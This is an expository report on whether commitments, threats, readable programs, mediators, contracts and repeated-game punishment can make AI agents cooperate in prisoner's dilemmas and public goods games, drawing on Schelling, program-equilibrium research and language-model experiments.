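# Whether commitment and deterrence between AI agents can secure cooperation where defection is dominant

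## Why defection wins, and what a threat or promise would have to change

In a social dilemma, each participant does what is best for itself, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. Examples include fishing fleets that empty a shared sea and neighbours who each wait for someone else to pay for a street lamp. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the standard models of these dilemmas. The models are now relevant to artificial intelligence because developers are building software agents, many of them based on large language models, that trade and negotiate with agents working for somebody else. People get out of social dilemmas partly by making binding promises and credible threats. Whether AI agents can do the same depends on what a promise or threat has to change.

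### The prisoner's dilemma and its larger relative

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, uses exactly these payoffs and describes cooperation as giving up 1 so that the other player gets 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists.

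Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gains 1 either way, so the player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant, meaning it gives its player more than any alternative, whatever the others choose. Dominance is also why talking beforehand does so little. If one player promises to cooperate and is believed, the other still gets 1 more by defecting.

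A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for treating equilibria as predictions: if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and this one gives each player half the payoff of mutual cooperation.

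The public goods game extends the problem to many players. Each of *n* players holds 1 unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, between 1 and *n*, and all players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. A contribution of 1 therefore adds α to the total but returns only α/*n* to the contributor. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and a factor of 1.5, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 and would be 0.5 better off keeping the unit, whatever the others do. Each player ends with 1.5 if all three contribute and with 1 if none do. A lone free-rider ends with 2, while the two contributors end with 1 each. Retaliation is harder to target than in a two-player game, because a player who answers a free-rider by withholding its own contribution hurts the remaining contributors just as much.

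Language models mostly play these games the way the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points. In one-shot games with no added mechanism, five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices, but it free-rode roughly 80% of the time in the public goods game. Agents that optimise this literally will probably cooperate only if the payoffs change.

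### Commitments, threats and promises

Much of the vocabulary for changing another player's incentives comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and nuclear strategy. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) treats a commitment as a surrender of choice. A player removes some of its own later options, or makes them worse for itself, to change what the other player expects and therefore does.

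An ordinary commitment fixes an action, while a threat fixes a response to what the other player does. Schelling calls this "a commitment to a strategy for second move". A threat is a declared response that would harm the other player if they do something unwanted, and a promise is a declared response they would welcome. An agreement needs a promise whenever somebody could profit by cheating on it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, because a firm that creditors could not sue would find it hard to borrow.

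Schelling uses "threat" more narrowly than is common, only for a response that the threatener would prefer not to carry out. He calls the announcement of something one would do anyway a "warning". Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, uses the wider sense, in which a threat is any pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. The wider sense is more convenient for social dilemmas, as long as one still asks, as Schelling does, whether the threatener would want to carry out the threat when the time came. A threat or promise is credible if the other player has reason to expect its maker to carry it out.

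Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence uses the prospect of a penalty to keep another player from doing something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined "compellence" for the attempt to make another player act. A deterrent can be set up in advance, like a minefield that explodes only if the other side enters it. Compellence usually requires starting something painful and continuing until the other side gives way, so it needs a deadline and a clear account of what would count as giving way.

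In a game with two actions, deterrence and compellence are nearly the same, since "do not defect" and "cooperate" are the same demand. They differ again when play continues over time. On Schelling's analysis, getting a player to stop defecting once it has started has much of the character of compellence. He also observes that "leave me alone" is a simple demand, while "'Cooperate' is inexact and open-ended". The payoff table leaves out that difficulty by reducing cooperation to one labelled move, which an agent sharing a fishery or dividing up a software project does not have.

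### Why binding oneself to an action achieves nothing

In some bargaining games, an unconditional commitment is enough for a player to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose two players must settle on one of two agreements or get nothing, and each prefers a different one. If one player binds itself to its preferred agreement first, the other must accept that agreement or get nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by committing to a move first. If one player irrevocably commits to cooperate and the other sees this, the other can get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting. It defects, and the committed player gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the commitment. If the player commits to defect instead, the other can get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it defects, as it would have anyway. Defection stays dominant under one-sided commitment, which economists call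 Stackelberg leadership, and under cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues accordingly place both among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma.

### The missing promise and the missing threat

It is more promising to commit to a rule of cooperating if the other player cooperates and defecting if it defects. This rule combines a promise with a threat, and the threat is much easier to believe. The difference is clearest when the players move in turn, with a follower who sees the leader's choice before responding.

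The follower's threat to meet defection with defection needs no backing, because once the leader has defected, the follower gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. The follower also promises to meet cooperation with cooperation, but once the leader has cooperated, it gets 2 from keeping that promise and 3 from breaking it. A leader who foresees this expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects and both get 1. If the follower could bind itself to the promise, the leader would expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate. Both would then get 2, which leaves the follower better off than if it had stayed free to break the promise.

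Schelling analyzes the same game with every payoff lowered by 1. When the players move in turn, the one who chooses second must be able to promise. When they choose simultaneously, "only a pair of promises can be effective". Threatening to defect would not help, since each player already expects mutual defection and can guarantee at least that payoff alone. Myerson shows that adding one more round does not help either, because a promise to use the last round to reward earlier friendliness is not credible when the promiser will have no reason to keep it. EconPort's teaching module *Commitment Problems and Devices* calls it a "commitment problem" when people miss their goals because they lack credible threats or promises, and in the plain prisoner's dilemma they lack credible promises.

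Costly punishment can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that after both players have seen the choices, each may give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 2, and that both adopt the strategy "cooperate, and punish the other if it defects". A player who defected would get 3, lose 2 and end with 1 instead of 2, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. Since both cooperate, neither has to give up anything to punish the other.

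The equilibrium rests on a threat that a self-interested player would not carry out. If one player defected, the victim would already be down to 0, and punishing would take it to −1 with no later benefit, because the game ends there. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out if the moment came. This is checked by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. At the last step neither player would punish, whatever has happened. Both players know this when they make their first choice, so they ignore the threat and defect.

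Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a coercive threat needs a matching assurance, since "One more step and I shoot" works only if stopping means not being shot. Here the assurance is "cooperate and I will not punish you", and the other player can believe it because punishing a cooperator would reduce the punisher's payoff by 1 for no return. With this kind of punishment, the promise is credible without a commitment device but the threat is not, which is the reverse of the plain dilemma. Any proposal for making AI agents cooperate by commitment or deterrence has to provide whichever of the two its setting lacks, because a device that provides the other adds nothing.

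### How large and how likely a penalty must be

Suppose that a defector loses an amount *F* with probability *p*, and that a cooperator never does. Against a cooperator, defecting now pays 3 − *pF* on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against a defector it pays 1 − *pF*, compared with 0. Both comparisons give the same condition: cooperation becomes the dominant action when

*pF* > 1.

The 1 on the right is the gain from defecting. A penalty of 2 therefore deters defection only if its probability is above one in two, and a penalty of 4 only if its probability is above one in four. A penalty of less than 1 fails even if it is certain. In the three-player public goods game, the gain from defecting is 0.5, so the threshold falls to 0.5.

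The same arithmetic applies to promises. Schelling suggests thinking of a commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to its own breach, and he points out that the commitment is empty if the penalty is smaller than the temptation. In the turn-taking game above, a follower's promise is credible if the follower is sure to lose a deposit of more than 1 for breaking it.

The probability *p* is the chance *d* that anyone detects the defection times the chance *q* that the punisher follows through once it is detected. The condition therefore becomes *dqF* > 1. Schelling makes the same division when he writes that enforcement depends on an authority able to punish and on an ability to tell when punishment is due. A high value of one factor can sometimes make up for a low value of another. If only one defection in five is detected but punishment then always follows, a penalty above 5 is enough.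 But if *q* is zero, as it was for the self-interested punisher in the last example, no penalty is large enough.

Raising *F* can backfire. Schelling remarks that because a successful threat never has to be carried out, a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. Suppose defection is detected half the time. A penalty of 4 that the punisher would impose nine times in ten gives *pF* = 1.8, which is enough to deter. If a penalty of 10 were so painful to impose that the punisher would go through with it only one time in ten, *pF* would be 0.5, which is not enough. Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Schelling suggests handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and bears none of the further losses, which would raise *q*.

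Punishers can also penalize cooperators by mistake. If this happens with probability *e*, cooperating loses *eF* on average and the condition tightens to (*p* − *e*)*F* > 1. Even a severe penalty deters nothing if it is as likely to fall on cooperators as on defectors, which is Schelling's point about assurances. Cooperation also becomes dominant only if *p* stays high enough whatever the other player does. That may hold for an outside enforcer. But if the only possible punisher is the other player, and it punishes only when it has itself cooperated, then cooperating is the best reply only to a cooperator, so two defectors will go on defecting.

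### Where evidence on these quantities comes from

Game theory shows what follows from given values of *d*, *q* and *F*, but it doesn't establish what values real agents face or whether they reason well enough for the result to apply. Experiments with people come closest to measuring *q*. *Economic Games*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that early cooperation in public goods experiments typically collapsed over the rounds, but became stable when participants could pay to punish free-riders. Subgame perfection predicts that nobody will pay to punish in a final round, and whatever motivates people to do so may be absent from a program. Studies of learning algorithms can show whether systems retaliate without being instructed to, though usually in very simple environments.

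Experiments on language models test the kind of agent this report is about, but the experimenter normally provides the enforcement and writes the rules into the prompt. Open-ended simulations let the agents do more of the detecting and punishing themselves, which makes it harder to tell what caused a good or bad result. Deployed systems have real stakes and real enforcement, but they seldom have a control group.

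Proofs and experiments can lead to different conclusions even about a single mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation among rational players. They also tested language models under the same four mechanisms. Under contracts, the models captured on average 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 23% under the form of reputation that the proof covers.

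## Conditional promises in games played once

In the turn-taking dilemma, both players get 2 instead of 1 if the follower is bound to copy the leader. The follower could bind itself by handing its move to a device that copies the leader, as long as the leader can inspect the device before choosing.

The follower's device must be open to inspection as well as binding. If the follower could choose its device in secret, it would do better with one that always defects, which earns 3 against a cooperating leader. A leader that worked this out would defect as before.

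### Two promises made at the same time

In the ordinary dilemma neither player moves first, so each might bind itself to a copying rule, cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, treat such a rule as a function from the other player's action to one's own, and note that a pair of rules may not determine the outcome. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules. If one player copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both rules, because one requires the players' actions to match and the other requires them to differ.

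Bastianello and Ismail's remedy is a convention for interpreting the players' rules. If one consistent outcome is at least as good for both players as every other consistent outcome, it takes effect. Otherwise, both get the worst payoff in the game. If both players use copying rules, each then earns 2, and neither gains by switching, since "always defect" would earn 1 and "do the opposite" would earn 0. Something outside the game, such as a computer or a trusted third party, must apply the convention.

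Nigel Howard, whom Bastianello and Ismail credit with the first study of conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma, took a different approach in 1971. In his metagames, the players' rules sit on different levels. Suppose first that the column player chooses a rule for answering the row player's action, while the row player simply chooses an action. This is not enough for cooperation, because against a cooperating row player "always defect" earns 3 and "copy" earns only 2. Now suppose the row player can respond to the column player's *rule*. If the row player adopts "cooperate if the other's rule is 'copy', and otherwise defect" and the column player adopts "copy", both cooperate. A column player who switched to any other rule would face defection and get at most 1, and a row player who defected against "copy" would also get 1. The rules are not circular, because the row player's rule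 refers to the column player's rule, which refers only to the row player's action.

### Programs that read each other's code

The theory of metagames doesn't explain how a player could see another's rule. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed having each player submit a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Because the source code is fixed before either program runs, each program can respond to the other's code without waiting for the other to act.

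The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, character by character. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this copy-checker earn 2 each. If a player submits anything else, the copy-checker defects and that player gets at most 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and to J. V. Howard (not the Howard of metagames) in 1988.

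The copy-checker is fragile because it compares the exact text of programs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version. The two versions defect against each other, even if they differ only in the name of a variable. Programmers must therefore agree on an exact text before their programs can cooperate, which is a demanding requirement for firms that build their agents separately.

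A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks whether any string of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only when the other program will too. An opponent therefore cannot get 3 by exploiting it, and can get at most the 2 from mutual cooperation.

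When the prover plays against its own copy, both cooperate. This is hard to see because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so it seems that neither search could get started and both would defect. They cooperate because of a result in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P outright. A consistent system cannot prove this condition for every statement, although the condition may sound trivial because proofs are supposed to be reliable.

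For the prover, let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". Anyone can verify the condition by reading the code. If a proof of P exists, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. If *k* is large enough for the proof to fit, both searches find it and both programs cooperate.

People build agents from large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about such a network's output. Running the network is easier, and in 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that relies on this. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates without checking what the other program would do. Otherwise, it simulates the other program with its own code as the input and copies the result.

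When two simulators meet, the first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each run has probability *e* of stopping the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after 1/*e* runs on average. The innermost run cooperates, every run above it copies that move, and both players get 2.

To see whether a player could do better against the simulator, suppose it submits a program that cooperates with probability *x*. The simulator then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. Under the shared payoffs, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The deviating player's average payoff is therefore

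1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*] − *x* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*.

If *e* is below one half, this payoff rises with *x*, so the best choice is to cooperate always and get 2. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2*e*, which is 1.2 when *e* is 0.1. (Oesterheld's own limit is two thirds, because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 for mutual defection.) A program cannot cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times and cannot tell the runs apart. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since an agent with any outside clue about whether its choice is real could cooperate in the simulation and then defect.

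A smaller *e* reduces a defector's gain but lengthens the simulation chains. When *e* is 0.01, always defecting earns only 1.02, but two simulators need a hundred runs on average to settle one game.

The prover and the simulator also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld shows in the 2022 note. If there is a proof that the simulator will cooperate, the prover cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, either without looking or by copying the prover. This implication, from a proof that the simulator cooperates to its actual cooperation, is what Löb's theorem needs, so the proof exists. Programmers therefore don't have to agree beforehand on whether to use proof or simulation. This removes much of the fragility of the copy-checker, which defects against both programs.

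With more than two players, simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues note that a program which simulates two others with probability 1 − *e* starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, which is more than one when *e* is below one half. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this, but a player who defects in the simulation may only be punishing somebody else, so the program can't always determine whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

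These programs are instances of a general result. In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two-player games in which each player may choose a device that responds to the other's device. Any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, if necessary by a lottery between outcomes, is produced by some equilibrium of the commitment game, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Commitment is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without a device. In the shared dilemma a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers payoffs of 2 each, but also lopsided ones such as 2.5 for one player and 1 for the other.

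### How much the programs need to know

So far each program has had the other's complete code. Real agents would usually know less, perhaps only how the other agent behaved in some trials or which company built it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) studies what happens to cooperation when agents have only partial information about each other.

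They first made the proof-based theory more rigorous by writing it out in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The work also settled an open question about what happens when the prover meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. Since nobody can exploit the prover, it must be the one that defects.

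The mirror-image design looks friendlier because it cooperates by default, yet two copies of it defect on each other. Löb's argument applies as before, but now yields a proof of defection. Giving an agent this trusting default would therefore reduce cooperation, even if the programmer meant to increase it.

Duclaux and colleagues then assembled eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, the prover, its mirror image and several simulators, and worked out how every pairing would play. When the programs had full access to each other's code, there were equilibria in which everyone cooperates, others in which everyone defects, and one in which players cooperate part of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose the prover with probability at least one in nine. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common,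 and every population ended in full cooperation.

In a model of partial knowledge, each program has a belief about which of eight programs its opponent might be, instead of seeing the opponent's code. It cooperates if it is confident enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the code. Cooperation appeared abruptly as the information improved. When programs required 80% confidence and the information was about the opponent's behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was only 14%, or 7% if the information was about the wording of the code. When they required certainty, they needed complete information to cooperate.

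The exact percentages depend on the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose. The outcomes of a few pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If their working assumption about that question is wrong, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

A more general theorem in the same work covers cases where each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other side observes. If each player settles on a single program, the only possible outcomes are then the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depends less on how much agents know about each other than on whether they know the part that would change if one of them planned to defect. Two agents might share a developer, an architecture and most of their training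 data, and still learn nothing from this about whether the other has been instructed to defect.

### Handing the choice to a mediator

Players who can't read each other's code may still trust a third party. A mediator is an outsider with a publicly known rule, to which each player may hand over its choice. Nobody has to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then becomes a third action:

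| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating gives a player a payoff 1 higher than defecting if the other player also delegates, and the same payoff otherwise, so a player risks nothing by delegating even if it expects the other to defect. The mediator provides the promise that the plain dilemma lacks, because a player who has delegated can no longer take advantage of the other's cooperation.

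In the three-player public goods game, the mediator must withhold contributions unless all three players delegate. If it contributed for only two, the third could stay out, keep its unit and end with 2, which is more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. The two who delegated lose nothing when the mediator withholds their contributions, since they end with 1 each either way. But a single player who refuses to delegate, or whose connection fails, prevents cooperation for everyone.

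### Paying for cooperation

A contract leaves each player free to choose its own action but changes what the actions pay. In the definition that Tewolde and colleagues use, it transfers payoff between the players, depending on what they do, without adding to the total. Suppose that both players of the shared dilemma have accepted a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
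|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, a player earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, so neither player needs to trust or predict the other. No money changes hands when both cooperate. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation dominant.

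This is stronger than what a mediator or a readable program achieves, but it depends on enforcement. If a court detects a lone defection only with probability *p*, the expected payment is 1.5*p*, and cooperation stays dominant only if *p* is above two thirds. The players also need something transferable that both value, such as money. A mediator doesn't need payments or a court, but it must control the actions of the players who delegate to it.

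The same payoff table would result if each player separately promised to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. The two payments cancel when both cooperate, and a lone defector pays without receiving. It is tempting to conclude that players don't need a joint contract and can each make their own binding offer. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, showed that this can fail even when everyone has full information and every promise is enforceable. They used a dilemma with these payoffs:

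| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay 2 for the other's cooperation, a lone defector keeps only 2, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But one player can do better if it instead offers slightly more than 1 for every act of cooperation, including its own, while the other's promise stands. The first player would now have to pay so much if it cooperated that it will certainly defect. The other player then gets slightly more than 0 by cooperating, thanks to the payment, and 0 by defecting. So it cooperates, and the first player ends with almost 3 instead of 2. Both players have the same reason to change their promises, and no equilibrium of this game with promises is efficient.

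Jackson and Wilkie's test for two players compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with what each player could earn if it alone could make promises. In their game, a player could earn 3 that way, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so cooperation does not survive. Some prisoner's dilemmas pass the test. With the shared payoffs, a player could buy the other's cooperation for just over 1, defect, and keep just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Unilateral promises can therefore support cooperation there, but they could not if the payoff for defecting alone were 3.1 instead of 3. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that such promises will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is true of only some versions.

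Requiring both players to accept the payments changes the result. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) add a vote between the promises and the game, in which either player can void all the payments. They show that any division of the largest possible total payoff can then be an equilibrium outcome, provided it leaves every player better off than some equilibrium of the original game. A player who changes its promise can expect both players to reject the payments and then defect, which leaves it with 0 in Jackson and Wilkie's example.

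That expectation is a little doubtful. Once a player has tampered, the payoffs are almost 3 and slightly above 0, so both players would do better to let the payments stand than to vote them down. Voting them down is still an equilibrium, but only because one vote is enough to reject them, so a player who expects the other to reject gains nothing by accepting. Voting on a complete contract that also rules out further offers would be safer. Jackson and Wilkie suggest such exclusive contracts for the same reason.

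Geffner and colleagues think it is usually unrealistic to let players void each other's binding promises, so they propose that players make promises in small steps. In each round, every player may add payments up to a fixed cap, and the promising continues only while everybody agrees. In their example, two players start from an equilibrium worth 0 to each, and another outcome is worth 10 to the first player and −3 to the second. The first promises the second 1 unit in each of six rounds, which changes that outcome's payoffs to 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, the promising stops and they return to the original equilibrium. The cap is small enough that no single round of promises can upset that equilibrium, so neither player can gain an advantage in one move.

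Jackson and Wilkie also show that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium of the original game. The third player may be an outsider who does nothing except hold a deposit. With two players, one can cancel the other's pledge to pay a penalty by promising to refund it. If the penalty goes to two recipients, either of them would have to refund twice what it receives to cancel the pledge. Other forms of bargaining may also work. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), Ellingsen and Paltseva found that a more general contracting game always has efficient equilibria.

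### Whether agents would find the cooperative equilibrium

All these theorems establish that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it, and mutual defection usually also remains an equilibrium. If the other player submits a program that always defects, no program earns more than 1 against it. If the other player refuses to delegate, delegating earns no more than defecting. A contract can make cooperation dominant once it is in force, but signing it has no effect if the other player rejects it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection, with any contract rejected, remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the mechanisms they study.

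How serious this is depends on how much a player loses by trying to cooperate. Against a player who always defects, a player that tries the prover, the mediator or an unsigned contract still gets a payoff of 1, the same as if it had defected. The simulator loses *e* on average, because it sometimes cooperates without checking what the other player will do. These losses are so small that agents that experiment have little reason to stay in mutual defection, which fits the simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues. But those populations included the prover from the start, so they show that cooperative programs can spread, not that anyone would invent them.

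Geffner and colleagues raise similar doubts about their own scheme. The required promises may be too complicated for players to discover, and even players who all want a deal may disagree about how to divide the gain. They propose publishing explicit constructions and setting a default, such as an equal split, that applies unless the players agree on something else. Both proposals are sensible, but they shift part of the problem from the agents to whoever sets the standard.

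Critch and colleagues make a more basic objection. An equilibrium between programmers assumes that each can predict what their program will do when it meets the other's, but even experts may guess wrong when the programs reason about each other. This can happen with a program only a few lines long, such as the friendly-looking one that defects on its own copy.

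## Punishment, reputation and costly signals in repeated games

Players who expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without contracts, mediators or readable code, because each can make its later choices depend on what the other does now. A defector then loses the cooperation it would otherwise have received in later rounds.

### How likely the next round must be

Suppose that after each round of the shared dilemma there is a probability δ, the continuation probability, that the players meet again. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting for good. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ), so two players who follow grim trigger each expect a total of

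2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or

δ ≥ 1/2.

A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the loss cancels the gain only if it expects at least one later round. When δ is 0.8, it expects four later rounds, so it risks losing 4 to gain 1. Grim trigger would still deter it if the other player noticed only one defection in four. The three-player public goods game has the same threshold, because a free-rider gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 in each later round once everyone stops contributing.

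The threat is credible because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. Neither player loses anything by carrying out the punishment, so the pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Their threshold applies to the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, but the arithmetic is identical. When the discount factor is below one half, players defect in every round of every equilibrium. At one half, many other equilibria appear at once.

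The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, shows how many equilibria a repeated game can have. Like the commitment folk theorem, it covers every combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 1 in the shared dilemma. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium produces each of these combinations. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this remains true for two players when every threat has to be credible. With more players, the result needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

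Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is cooperating together in six rounds of every ten while the same player cooperates alone in the other four. The players then average 2.4 and 1.2, and the exploited player accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it over the other equilibria.

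### A known last round

If both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, the threat of punishment disappears. Both defect in round 100 because there is no later round in which to punish them. Both also defect in round 99, since neither can influence what happens in round 100. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so each player ends with 100 when both could have had 200 by cooperating.

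Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, point out that reasoning back from a known last round leads to defection in every round, for any finite number of rounds. They add that this fits badly with the many experiments in which people cooperate for at least part of the game. Experiments are also needed to find out whether language models reason back from an announced last round.

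The argument relies on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that the last round has only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoit and Krishna and by Friedman showing that if the one-round game has several equilibria, results like the folk theorem can hold even for a fixed number of rounds. Players can then threaten to finish on an equilibrium that is worse for the defector. The second assumption is that the number of rounds is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a tiny gap in this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible again. Designers of settings for agents can get the same benefit more simply by ending the interaction at random.

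### Making someone willing to punish

Grim trigger works in the prisoner's dilemma because it punishes by defecting, which the punisher wants to do anyway. Other punishments lower the punisher's own payoff. In a single game, a victim would not give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a defector's by 2. Repetition can change this if, for example, the players follow a rule that the victim punishes the defector at the end of the round and both cooperate from the next round on. If the victim does not punish, both defect for good.

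When δ is 0.8, a victim that punishes loses 1 and then expects 8 from later cooperation, for a total of 7. A victim that does not punish expects only 4, so punishing is worthwhile, and the defector ends the round with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had by cooperating. The threat of mutual defection against a victim that does not punish is also credible, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium. The rule works whenever δ is at least one half.

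In other games, carrying out the punishment for not punishing may itself hurt the punisher, so players must face a further punishment if they fail to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a chain of such punishments, each enforcing the one before. The punishments may have to keep growing more severe along the chain, which is impossible when players discount the future because their possible future losses are then limited.

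Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that the same punishments can deter both defection and failure to punish. A simple penal code consists of one planned course of play and, for each player, one punishment, which is also a course of play. A player's punishment starts whenever that player departs from the code, whether by defecting, failing to punish someone else or resisting its own punishment, in which case the punishment restarts. Abreu proved that a simple penal code can support any course of play that some pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can support. With *n* players, *n* + 1 courses of play are therefore enough, however complicated the history.

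In the shared dilemma, a code might require a player who defects to do one round of penance, cooperating while the victim defects, before both return to cooperation. With δ at 0.8, the totals are as follows.

| Situation | Follow the code | Depart from it once |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cooperating | 10 | 9.4 |
| The defector owes a round of penance | 8 | 7.4 |

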